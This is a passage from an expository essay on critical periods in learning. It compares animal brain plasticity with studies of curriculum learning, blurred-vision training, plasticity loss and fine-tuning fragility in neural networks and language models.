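Higher brain areas depend on stable signals from lower ones, so it helps if the lower areas settle first. If a cell that responded to vertical edges began responding to horizontal ones, every cell that used it to recognize the letter T would receive misleading input. If this theory is right, restoring plasticity in a lower area should damage the abilities that depend on that area, as happened to depth perception in the adult mice that lacked the usual rise in CCN1.

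But a lower area might not need to stop changing, because the higher area could perhaps keep up if the changes were slow enough. And a zebra finch's song becomes fixed even though nothing obvious depends on its exact form. Frankenhuis and Walasek note that few evolutionary models have examined sequences of sensitive periods, so nobody has worked out in detail when this need for stability would favor complete closure.

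Plasticity also takes energy. Fruit flies bred to learn well evolve shorter lives. Starving flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory that takes a lot of energy to form, and they form it more easily again once they are fed. This shows that an animal can give up some learning to save energy, but it is not a sensitive period, because feeding reverses the change at any age.

Saving energy is a less convincing reason for a brain to lock its circuits for life, because some of the brakes on plasticity, including perineuronal nets, also use energy. Frankenhuis and Walasek reply that an animal that had never been plastic would not need brakes, so the energy they use is part of the energy that plasticity requires. That seems like the right way to count it, but it doesn't show that an adult saves energy by building them. The risk of overwriting useful knowledge is a better reason for locking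 circuits. Most of the models leave this risk out and give plasticity a penalty that does not grow with the amount of plasticity.

### Searching widely, then narrowly

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method of searching for good solutions named after the slow cooling of metal. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but much worse than the best. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, with a probability of

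e^(−d/T)

where d is how much worse the solution is and T is the "temperature". If d is 1, the search accepts the worse solution 61 percent of the time when T is 2, but less than 1 percent of the time when T is 0.2. The search starts hot and cools, so it explores widely at first and later refines what it has found. On this view, children try unlikely ideas because they are still at a high temperature.

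*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) tested the comparison with 281 people aged 5 to 55. Participants had 25 choices to collect as many points as possible from a grid of 64 tiles, where neighboring tiles had similar values. The researchers fitted a model with three settings to each person's choices. Random choice fell steeply until about age 8, and deliberate exploration of uncertain tiles fell steeply until about 9. The tendency to generalize from one tile to its neighbors increased until about 13, though that age is much less certain.

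The team then let several search algorithms adjust the same three settings, starting from those of the five- and six-year-olds. The best algorithm followed a path similar to the one from younger to older participants until adolescence, when the two diverged. None of the algorithms found settings that reliably scored higher than those of adults over 25, so by adulthood people have settled on an efficient strategy for this game.

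In the game, the youngest children explored more tiles than adults did, but the best tile they found was usually worse. Exploration might still help them learn about the world in general, but the experiment can't show a later benefit because it tested each person at only one age. Researchers also disagree about whether younger children explore more widely. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites experiments with physical objects in which older children explored more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves.

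The annealing theory also leaves open what should set the rate of cooling, which could follow a timer or depend on how well the search is going. And choosing at random in a game doesn't mean that a brain circuit is easy to change.

Large early changes can also leave a learner stuck with a bad solution. In Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, Scott Alexander describes a cousin in his thirties who has refused tomatoes since one burst in his mouth when he was very young. Alexander suggests that children change their beliefs in larger steps than adults, so one bad experience is more likely to leave them with a "trapped prior", a belief so strong that it biases how they interpret any later evidence.

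Suppose a tomato deserves 7 out of 10 but the cousin expects 1, and his experience is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.9 on his expectation and 0.1 on the tomato's true score. He experiences 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. If he then moves his expectation a tenth of the way toward what he experienced, it rises from 1 to 1.06. If he had experienced the tomato as a 7, it would have risen to 1.6. If he avoids tomatoes altogether, his expectation never changes, much as a chick that avoids unfamiliar objects learns little about them.

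This would give early experience the lasting influence that plain Bayesian updating does not. But the evidence is anecdotal, and Alexander admits he can't explain which events have this effect. As a child he once thought he would drown at a beach, but he now likes beaches as much as anyone.

### A timer or learning itself?

The theories are easiest to tell apart by what they predict when experimenters withhold experience or remove a brake, or when the world changes:

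| Theory | Experience withheld | World changes | Brake removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | Plasticity lasts longer | Experienced learners adapt slowly unless they notice the change | Chance events change the learner too much |
| Evolved timing | The window may close on schedule or wait, depending on what worked for the species' ancestors | More plasticity remains if ancestors met similar changes | Plasticity returns, usually at some cost |
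| Entrenchment | Plasticity lasts longer because nothing gets in the way | New learning is hardest where it conflicts with old | Old learning still interferes |
| Dependence | Later stages are delayed or disrupted | Lower areas adapt less than higher ones | Abilities that rely on the circuit suffer |
| Cost | No clear prediction | Plasticity becomes worth more of its cost | Energy use rises or old knowledge is lost |
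| Search | Cooling continues if it follows age | The learner has to "reheat" | Search becomes wider and less efficient |

Zebra finches provide the best evidence that learning itself can end a critical period, because a young bird can lose its plasticity for a syllable it has mastered while it can still learn others.

Other results require something like a timer, because neither accumulated evidence nor entrenchment predicts them. Chicks kept in the dark soon lose the ability to imprint, and mice that received immature inhibitory cells went through a second critical period.

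The visual cortex stays plastic for longer in animals raised in the dark. The learning theories could explain this, but it could also be that darkness delays a timer by slowing the maturation of inhibition. In 2003 Lamberto Maffei and colleagues studied mice that overproduce BDNF, which lets inhibition mature without light. They found that when these mice were raised in the dark, their critical period was indistinguishable from that of mice raised in the light. Accumulated visual evidence can't have ended it, because the mice had seen nothing.

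Adult circuits can still change in the way young ones do when brakes are removed, which is evidence against entrenchment as a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence for a timer, because a brake could be how a brain stores what it has learned, as inhibition may be in young zebra finches. To show that a timer controls a brake, researchers have to find that the brake develops on schedule in animals that have had nothing to learn.

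## Do the limitations of infancy help learning?

The human brain is most plastic in infancy, when the senses, memory and movement are at their weakest. A newborn sees a blurred, nearly colorless world, remembers little for long and can't crawl. In 1982 the psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny argued that these limits are useful because they simplify what a baby first has to learn. For example, a baby who sees clearly only what is close can learn the sizes of nearby things before having to work out that a distant adult is as big as a close one.

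Turkewitz and Kenny also thought that when one sense starts late, the earlier ones can develop without competition. Experiments on birds support this. In 1992 Robert Lickliter and Todd Hellewell reported that bobwhite quail can learn a particular hen's call while still in the egg, but not if experimenters show them patterned light at the same time. But Lickliter and colleagues found in 2002 that the embryos learned faster than usual when a light flashed in time with the call.

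The idea that limits help learning has two versions. In one, the learner's capacity grows, as when a child's memory improves while the speech around her stays the same. In the other, the input gets harder, as when a teacher moves from short sentences to long ones. Researchers use "curriculum" to mean an order of experience, usually from simple to complex. A baby's poor eyesight fits both versions, because it is a limit of the body that also simplifies the images reaching the brain.

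### Less is more

Newport proposed the best-known form of the first version in 1990. She called it "less is more" and suggested that children learn grammar well because they take in only small pieces of language at a time.

Suppose a sign in American Sign Language has three parts and its meaning has three elements. An adult who takes in the whole sign could match any combination of parts with any combination of elements. There are seven combinations of each, so 49 matches are possible. A child who takes in one part and one element at a time has only 3 × 3 = 9 to consider. The child's small memory leads her to the right kind of match if the language builds meanings from small parts.

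In 1993 Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea with a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and receives a copy of its previous internal state as memory. The network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", for example, it had to predict the plural verb "feed" to agree with "boys", even though "Mary" and "chases" come in between.

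The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he did either of two things:

- **He simplified the input.** The network first saw only simple sentences, and Elman then raised the share of complex ones in steps.
- **He limited the memory.** The network saw the full mixture, but Elman erased its memory after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened the interval in steps until he stopped erasing it.

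Elman's explanation relied on a form of entrenchment. A network trained on complex sentences too early may settle on a wrong pattern, and its weights then become hard to change.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the benefit in 1999. Their networks learned the full mixture without any help. When they made the language more like English by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences made the results worse.

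The most likely reason for the difference was the size of the network's random starting weights. An error signal shrinks as it passes back through a small weight, so a weight of 0.05 passes on only a twentieth of it. Rohde and Plaut found that networks with very small starting weights got stuck on a poor solution, while the same training worked with larger weights. Elman's curriculum may therefore have helped by compensating for starting weights that were too small.

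Rohde and Plaut also explained why a curriculum may be unnecessary. A recurrent network learns links between neighboring words first, because the error signals that link distant words are weaker. It therefore progresses from simple to complex patterns even when its input mixes the two.

The growing-memory version still has some support. In 2025 Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki trained small GPT-2 models on speech addressed to children. Models whose memory for earlier words started short and gradually grew did better on grammar tests than models with a fixed memory limit or no limit. The result shows that a growing memory can help a small model trained on little data, but not that such a model needs one.

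### Blurred faces

Children treated early for cataracts have lasting trouble with faces, usually explained as the result of missing an experience during a critical period. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggested instead that these children never have a newborn's blurry vision, because their eyes have matured by the time they begin to see. Blur hides small details such as the edge of an eyebrow, so a learner has to use the arrangement of the whole face.

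Vogelsang and colleagues tested whether early blur helps learning by training networks on blurred faces, sharp faces, or both in either order. Networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones developed filters covering larger areas of the image and could recognize faces across a wide range of blur. Networks trained only on sharp faces did poorly on blurred ones. The researchers concluded that early blur may have an adaptive function.

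Unsurprisingly, a network that has never seen a blurred face is bad at recognizing one. In 2021 Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found that training from blurred to sharp images made networks robust to blur for faces but not for objects, because the object networks lost their robustness once they moved on to sharp images. In contrast, *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* found that starting with blurred images helped a network learn basic object categories, and that this also helped it learn finer ones later.

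The human evidence is weaker than the simulations. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* acknowledges that children who gain sight late start with better vision than newborns do, but have also been blind. Either difference could cause their difficulties.

There is also evidence that the explanation doesn't hold for children treated in their first year. In 1999 Daphne Maurer and colleagues measured the acuity of 28 babies just after treatment for cataracts, at ages from one week to nine months. Their acuity was no better than a newborn's, so they did start with blurred vision. But it began to improve after as little as an hour of sight, so they may still have had too little time with blurred vision.

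The National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. A trial could separate the effect of blur from that of blindness, but it would be risky because blur in one eye can cause amblyopia.

### Children who gained color vision all at once

The same group later made a similar argument about color. *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024) reported that removing the color from pictures made them much harder to recognize for children who had gained sight through Project Prakash, but not for other children of the same age. MIT News explains that the treated children saw rich color from their first day of sight and may have come to rely on it too much.

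The researchers simulated this with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. According to Yale Scientific, they trained one copy on gray images before introducing color, as in normal development. The simulations supported the idea that starting with full color makes a network depend on color.

The human result may be a statistical artifact. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, point out that many of the other children scored near 100 percent, which makes even a real difference look small. Suppose the other children recognize 98 percent of color pictures and 95 percent of gray ones, while the treated children recognize 80 and 60 percent. The treated children lose 20 points and the others only 3. But the others' error rate more than doubles, from 2 to 5 percent, while the treated children's doubles, from 20 to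 40 percent.

A fairer comparison uses the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the proportion correct. On this scale, the treated children fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and the others from 3.9 to 2.9, so losing color affects both groups about equally. When Wallis and Martin reanalyzed the real data this way, they found that the results were 3 to 33 times more likely if the groups did not differ in their use of color than if they did, depending on the assumptions. The original finding therefore depends on which scale is right, and log-odds seem more suitable for scores so close to the maximum.

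### Giving a network a simulated childhood

Better simulations have combined several limits. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to alter a network's training images. Early images were blurred, pale and low in contrast, and they gradually improved during training.

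The main test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane covered in elephant skin:

shape bias = choices by shape / (choices by shape + choices by texture)

Adults score about 0.96 on shape bias, while a standard ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, scored 0.34. A version that passed quickly through its simulated childhood scored 0.70 and was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the standard network, at 65.0 percent compared with 63.0. A version that developed at an intermediate pace scored 0.83, but its accuracy was 4.3 points below the standard network's. The slowest version scored 0.90. Training at the intermediate pace also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

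Blur mattered less than earlier studies had assumed. In a separate comparison, a network with only the development of acuity scored 0.41, one with only the development of contrast sensitivity scored 0.73, and one with all three kinds of development scored 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain that removing faint patterns leaves mainly the outlines of objects, whereas a blurred image can still contain a lot of texture. Each score comes from a single network, so small differences mean little.

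Order mattered too. When the team shuffled the simulated ages, the network relied less on shape. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested order more thoroughly in networks that learned from videos of objects without labels. The table gives their errors on distorted images, on a scale where lower is better:

| Color during training | Error |
|---|---|
| Gray to color | 84.8 |
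| The same images in random order | 87.3 |
| Full color throughout | 90.8 |
| Color to gray | 94.1 |

The reversed network was trained on nearly gray images last, which may explain part of its high error. The comparison with random order is the fairest test of the effect of order, and it showed a benefit of only 2.5 points.

### What babies have in front of them

A baby's limited movement also determines what it sees. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* describes recordings from small cameras on babies' heads. Before three months, babies have a face in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually less than two feet away. Around their first birthday this falls to about 6 minutes, and they often see hands instead, most of them holding something.

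In 2023 Saber Sheybani, Zoran Tiganj and colleagues tested whether a network learns better when it is trained on visual experience in the order babies have it. They divided head-camera videos by the babies' ages and trained several kinds of model on them without labels. Models that started with the youngest babies' videos did best on later recognition tasks. The team traced the benefit to young babies seeing slower, simpler scenes. This is good evidence that early visual experience can be useful initial training data for a network, though the cameras recorded far more detail than the youngest babies could see.

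Cai and colleagues simulated the missing limits of immature vision on about 35,000 frames from one child's camera. After a first phase of degraded images and a longer phase of ordinary training, a ResNet correctly named 63.0 percent of objects in the child's surroundings. The figure was 56.3 percent when the first phase was in random order and 54.9 percent after standard training. The first two networks both finished with ordinary images, so ending on clear ones can't alone explain the benefit. But the standard network was slightly better on clear photographs from another collection and much better at recognizing silhouettes, with 54.4 percent correct compared with 41.1 percent.

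These recordings have become large enough to train modern networks. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that the SAYCam collection has about 400 hours of video from three children, and the newer BabyView collection has more than 800 hours from 31. A model trained on only 61 hours from one child learned to match some words with objects.

A child's viewpoint can help learning even when the order of experiences stays the same. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained networks on video of parents naming objects for their children. With 200 naming events, a network trained on the child's view identified 16.1 percent of objects correctly, compared with 8.3 percent for one trained on the parent's view. Toddlers tend to hold objects close to their faces, so a named object often fills much of the picture.

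### Does text need an order?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized the term "curriculum learning" in machine learning in 2009. In one experiment, they first trained a network on text containing only the 5,000 most common words, then added 5,000 words at a time until the vocabulary reached 20,000. This network predicted words slightly better than one trained with the full vocabulary from the start.

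The benefit has turned out to be limited. In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared thousands of ways to order the training examples for image classifiers. In ordinary training, putting easy examples first was no better than putting hard ones first or using a random order. It did help when training was short or many of the labels were wrong.

Results for language have been similar. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits models to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child might hear by early adolescence. Curricula were the most popular approach in its first round but mostly gave little or no improvement.

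Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested the order of training data over a much longer run. They trained Pythia models, a family of language models commonly used in research, on 300 billion tokens of text. They sorted the same samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety, and compared each order with a random one.

A statistical model divided training into phases according to changes in the networks' weights. The networks went through the same sequence of phases under every training order, but the time they spent in each phase differed. The analysis covered only the smallest models, with 14 million parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

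The order of the training text did affect how stable training was in small models. Those trained on text in random order got worse late in training, and sorting the text reduced the signs of instability. These differences were smaller in models with 410 million parameters. The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by variety of verbs improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, while sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on some quantifiers by about 14 points.

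Reversing the order of samples sorted by verb variety removed much of the ordering's advantage in accuracy, so direction mattered. But sorting the samples also changed which sources came first, and the supposedly easy end contained a lot of computer code. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether order matters than of whether a childlike order helps.

Developers change the mix of text in midtraining, though not usually to put easy text first. Elgaar and Amiri note that the open language model OLMo 2 was trained on a larger share of high-quality text at that stage.

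Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, trained models on a more childlike sequence of piano music, poetry and then prose. In the smallest models, this reduced perplexity by 17.5 percent compared with training on the same amount of prose alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The advantage fell to 5.0 percent when the prose-only model got extra training on prose to make up for the poetry stage. Somewhat larger models kept a 5.5 percent advantage when they and the prose-only models were trained until they had almost stopped improving.

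Music alone also helped, but simple computer-generated music worked as well as real performances when there was three times as much of it. Poetry is English text, so it could help regardless of where it came in the sequence. Nomura did not test poetry alone or the reverse order, and the count of extra training left out the music stage. The models were also tiny, with at most 400,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

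Across these studies, ordering the examples helps most when a model is small, training is short or the examples are unreliable. Babies certainly get unreliable examples, but they have years to learn from them.

### Making adults learn like children

The most direct human test of "less is more" is to limit adults' capacity and see whether they learn better. In 1999 Barbara Cochran, Janet McDonald and Susan Parault had adults learn signs while counting tones. The distracted learners were less likely to treat signs as fixed wholes, a common problem among people who start signing late. In 2001 Alan Kersten and Julie Earles limited the input instead. Adults learned a miniature language better if they heard single words first than if they heard whole sentences from the start.

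In 2022 Eleonore Smalle, Riikka Möttönen and colleagues played adults a continuous stream of syllables containing hidden made-up words. In one experiment some participants had first done a tiring memory task, and in another some received magnetic pulses that reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. Both treatments improved recognition of the hidden words, especially when people were unsure whether they remembered them.

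These experiments show that a limitation can improve at least some kinds of learning in people during a short session, but not that children's limits explain why they eventually learn languages better than adults. Among children of the same age, those who are better at remembering unfamiliar sounds tend to know more words, the opposite of what we would expect if a smaller memory always helped.

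## Do artificial neural networks have critical periods?

Artificial neural networks have no maturing inhibitory cells or perineuronal nets, so any critical period would have to come from learning itself or from how people train them. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reported that networks do have critical periods and compared them with those of kittens.

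### Blurred photographs

Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained each network on sharp photographs for 160 epochs (passes through the whole collection), so every network had the same amount of training on sharp photographs, however long the blur had lasted.

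Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended up much less accurate, making up to three times the usual number of errors. To find the most vulnerable stage, the team also blurred the photographs for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. Blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and had little or no effect later. These experiments tested accuracy on sharp photographs, whereas the studies in which early blur helped a network mostly tested how well it coped with blur or used shape.

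Other early deficits did less harm. Networks that first saw every photograph upside down, or first learned the categories with their names shuffled, recovered fully. Replacing the photographs with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues explain that blur is worse because a network learns from it that photographs contain no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise. This explanation fits entrenchment, and the effect of noise resembles that of darkness, which keeps a kitten's visual cortex plastic.

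The effect also appeared in other types of network and with handwritten digits, and it was larger in networks with more layers.

### Which connections matter

To find out what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which shows how much a network's answers depend on each weight. The penalty that made language models hold on to their first language used the same quantity. For a network choosing between two answers, the Fisher information of one weight for one image is

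F = (change in p per unit change in the weight)² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the probability the network gives to the first answer. Suppose p is 0.80. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises p to 0.81, then F = 1² / 0.16 = 6.25. If the same change in another weight raises p only to 0.8001, F is 0.000625, and the network could lose that weight with almost no effect. Averaging over images and adding up all the weights gives a total for the network.

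In networks trained on sharp photographs, this total rose steeply and then fell, although accuracy kept slowly improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the total. Networks trained normally relied mostly on their middle layers, but a long period of blur shifted this reliance to the top layers, which handle the image as a whole. The middle layers partly regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the network's reliance on each layer hardly changed again if it ended late.

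These measurements show where the damage is, but not what causes it. A weight that strongly affects the answer isn't necessarily hard to change.

### Two pathways and one signal

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) looked for the cause of critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another. It can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently.

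Suppose two pathways, like two eyes, carry the same signal, and their strengths u and v should add up to 1. Each pathway has two layers with the same weight, so its strength is the square of that weight. Gradient descent then gives

du/dt = 4u(1 − u − v)

dv/dt = 4v(1 − u − v)

The term in brackets is the remaining error, and each pathway grows at a rate proportional to both that error and its own strength. If both pathways start at 0.01, they grow together and stop at 0.5 each.

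The model has a critical period even though its learning rule never changes. If we block learning in v until u reaches 0.99, the two strengths add up to 1 and no error remains. When v can learn again, its growth rate is 4 × 0.01 × 0 = 0, so it stays at 0.01 however long training continues. If we then cover the strong pathway, the output drops to 0.01, much as a kitten seems blind when it has to use the eye that was closed. But if we block v only after both pathways have reached 0.5, nothing changes, because no error is left to train either of them.

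A much shorter block can also do lasting harm. Suppose it ends when u is 0.09 and v is still 0.01. From then on both grow by the same percentage, so u stays nine times as strong and they finish at 0.90 and 0.10. This advantage for the stronger pathway depends on depth. If a pathway has D layers with the same weight, its growth rate is D² × u^(2 − 2/D) × error. With one layer, this is just the error, so both pathways gain equal amounts whatever their strength. The same block then has these results:

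| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of open pathway | Final strength of blocked pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend when they simulated pathways with 2 to 13 layers. Their layers have separate weights, which changes the constant in the equation but not the advantage of the stronger pathway.

They also reproduced an experiment that Ray Guillery published in 1972. Guillery closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the open eye could no longer see. In their simulation, they blocked one pathway for a time and permanently removed a single feature from the other. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature. When they blocked a pathway halfway through training, it lost only the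 features that the network had not yet learned. Similarly, a young zebra finch can be closed to one syllable while still open to another.

### Can the weak pathway recover?

Two eyes never receive exactly the same input, and even a small difference can let the weak pathway recover. Suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the best solution uses 0.5 of each. The error signal for v is now

(0.5 − v) + 0.9 × (0.5 − u)

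While v is blocked at 0.01, u rises to about 0.94, its best value without v. When the block ends, the signal for v is 0.49 − 0.9 × 0.441 = 0.093. Because this is no longer zero, both pathways eventually return to 0.5, whatever their depth.

However, deeper pathways take much longer to recover. A one-layer pathway starts to recover at a rate of 0.093. With two layers the rate is 4 × 0.01 × 0.093 = 0.0037, which is 25 times slower, and with three it is about 50 times slower. An experimenter who stops training too soon could mistake this slow recovery for permanent damage. Kleinman and colleagues gave both pathways the same input, so nothing in their model drives such a recovery.

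In their two-pathway model, the network always learns to give the right output as long as both pathways are open. To test whether early training can impair a skill, they trained networks to fill in missing numbers in a table, as a film service does when it predicts ratings. The networks saw 2,000 of the table's 10,000 entries, which had five underlying patterns. Some networks had first trained on a table with ten patterns. The longer this first stage lasted, the worse three-layer networks did on the missing entries, but starting with a simpler table did no harm.

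Depth is again part of the explanation, but the comparison with one-layer networks is limited evidence, because those networks never learn anything about missing entries and so were unaffected by the first table. The amount of later data is more informative, since the harm disappeared when the deeper networks were later trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. When there are few entries, many solutions fit them equally well and earlier training influences which one the network reaches, but enough entries rule out the wrong solutions.

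### Raising the learning rate again

Achille and colleagues lowered the learning rate by 3 percent after every epoch in their main experiment, so a network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs started on sharp ones with about a twentieth of the original rate. When they repeated the experiment with a constant rate, the critical period remained, although it lasted longer, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But they fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, and such a low rate might itself prevent recovery.

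Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet and got the same drop in accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its original value of 0.1 when the sharp images began made the networks almost as accurate as ones trained on sharp images throughout. Higher learning rates after the blur led to better recovery, and a rate of 0.001 made the result worse if the blur ended at epoch 20 or 40.

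Resetting the rate also solved a related problem called warm-starting, in which a network trains on a small part of the data before it gets the rest. Pawlak's networks first trained on 1,000 clear photographs, 2 percent of the total, and ended up less accurate than networks that had all the photographs from the start. The reset closed this gap completely.

The original claim was that no amount of further training could repair the damage from blur. Pawlak's result suggests that the networks had a sensitive period under one training schedule, since they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy under a different one. Achille and colleagues could also lengthen the period by strengthening weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier research placed critical periods near the start of training without identifying the exact epoch,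 and proposes a way to find it during a run.

Some damage may be harder to repair. When Pawlak corrupted the images in only some categories, networks kept confusing those categories with others, and he reports that raising the learning rate helped less. Such damage is also easy to miss, because overall accuracy can remain high. His experiments used one kind of network and one collection of small photographs, so the same reset may not work for other networks or images.

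Early learning can also disappear without a reset. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small models to predict numbers generated by hidden rules. With an intermediate number of rules, the models first developed a general method that also worked for rules they had never seen. They later came to rely on the particular rules in their training data and got worse at new ones. Further training favored the second method because it was more accurate on the training data, even though it was more complex.

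### Losing the ability to learn new things

A network harmed by blurred images early in training has trouble with one skill because of the data it received at that stage. Researchers test for this by varying when the network receives the bad data. Loss of plasticity is a more general problem, in which long training makes a network worse at learning new material. Researchers test for it by varying how long the network trains before they introduce something new. Forgetting is a separate problem, because a network can lose an old skill and still learn new ones easily.

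*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding token embeddings, on a repeating cycle of eight languages, using 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After every cycle, the team trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured its error throughout, and discarded the copy. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up in each language, so a falling rate can't explain the results.

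All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but larger ones did so later. The decline began straight after the first cycle in the model with 5 million parameters, and after the seventh in the one with 83 million. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5 percent, presumably because other languages helped it with Vietnamese. From all eight models the team estimated when the decline begins:

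T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by only about 1.8. The formula puts the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers have already gone beyond that, training Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. But these figures are extrapolated from models with at most 314 million parameters, and the measured effects were small.

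Three of the smaller models also got worse when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline didn't require a changing series of languages, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer to fall below its starting point on the constant mixture (475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion on the changing series). The team looked for a cause in the size of the weights, units that had become nearly inactive, and parts of the model that attended to almost everything or almost nothing, but none of these consistently matched the decline. In one model, more than 95 percent of the units in a layer were nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no increase in such units after the fifth cycle.

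Average error during training on Vietnamese depends on both how well the model does at the start and how fast it improves. A model could therefore score worse because its earlier training had become less relevant to Vietnamese, even if it learned just as quickly. Testing several new languages or a different kind of task would help show how general the loss is.

### Fragile language models

Longer pretraining can also make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it was trained on more text. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent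 worse on a test of instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

The saved versions also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, the researchers trained their own models of 15 million to 90 million parameters and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Some of these models still got worse with longer pretraining, even when the researchers chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

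The cause seems to be fragility more than resistance to change. When the team added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models that had trained for longer lost more of what they knew. Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests why. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. If s is the strength of a pattern and c measures the effect of the noise, learning that pattern changes the error after noise by

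s × (c − s)

When c is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 3. Learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, because noise in the newly used weights adds more error than learning the pattern removes. A network that keeps learning weaker patterns can therefore improve as long as its weights aren't disturbed, but if someone changes them, it can do worse than a network that stopped learning earlier.

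Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate limits this damage, but may keep the model from learning the new task well. So although a high rate rescued Pawlak's image networks, it could harm a language model whose earlier knowledge is worth keeping.

### Starting on code or another language

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) tested whether useful but different text early in training harms later learning. The study used models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some trained on English for the first half of training, and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all trained on three parts English to one part of the other material. The learning rate stayed constant after a brief warm-up.

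At all three sizes, models that had started on other material finished with a higher error on English. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, but English made up 87.5 percent of training for the models that started on it and only 37.5 percent for the others. As with the Romanian adoptees, the timing and amount of experience changed together. Harwani and Zheng consider the training long enough for the models to have largely stopped improving. Yet the largest model was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, little more than one byte per parameter, so it could probably have improved with more English at any stage.

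Their experiments on images give clearer evidence that the effect of early training depends on network size. Networks first learned random labels for pictures and then mostly correct ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, but large networks showed almost no difference. The small networks also reused more of the units that had been most active in the first stage. By the end they had lost most of the random labels, so early training can impair later learning even when a network doesn't retain what it first learned.

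Harwani and Zheng reduced the harm in language models by replacing 30 percent of training steps, from the start, with steps on a small sample of English. This lowered the final error on English for every type of early material, and the average error across both kinds of text. But it raised the share of English in training from 37.5 to about 56 percent. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give every model the same total amount of English and change only when it comes.

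## When do the learned dispositions of language models become fixed?

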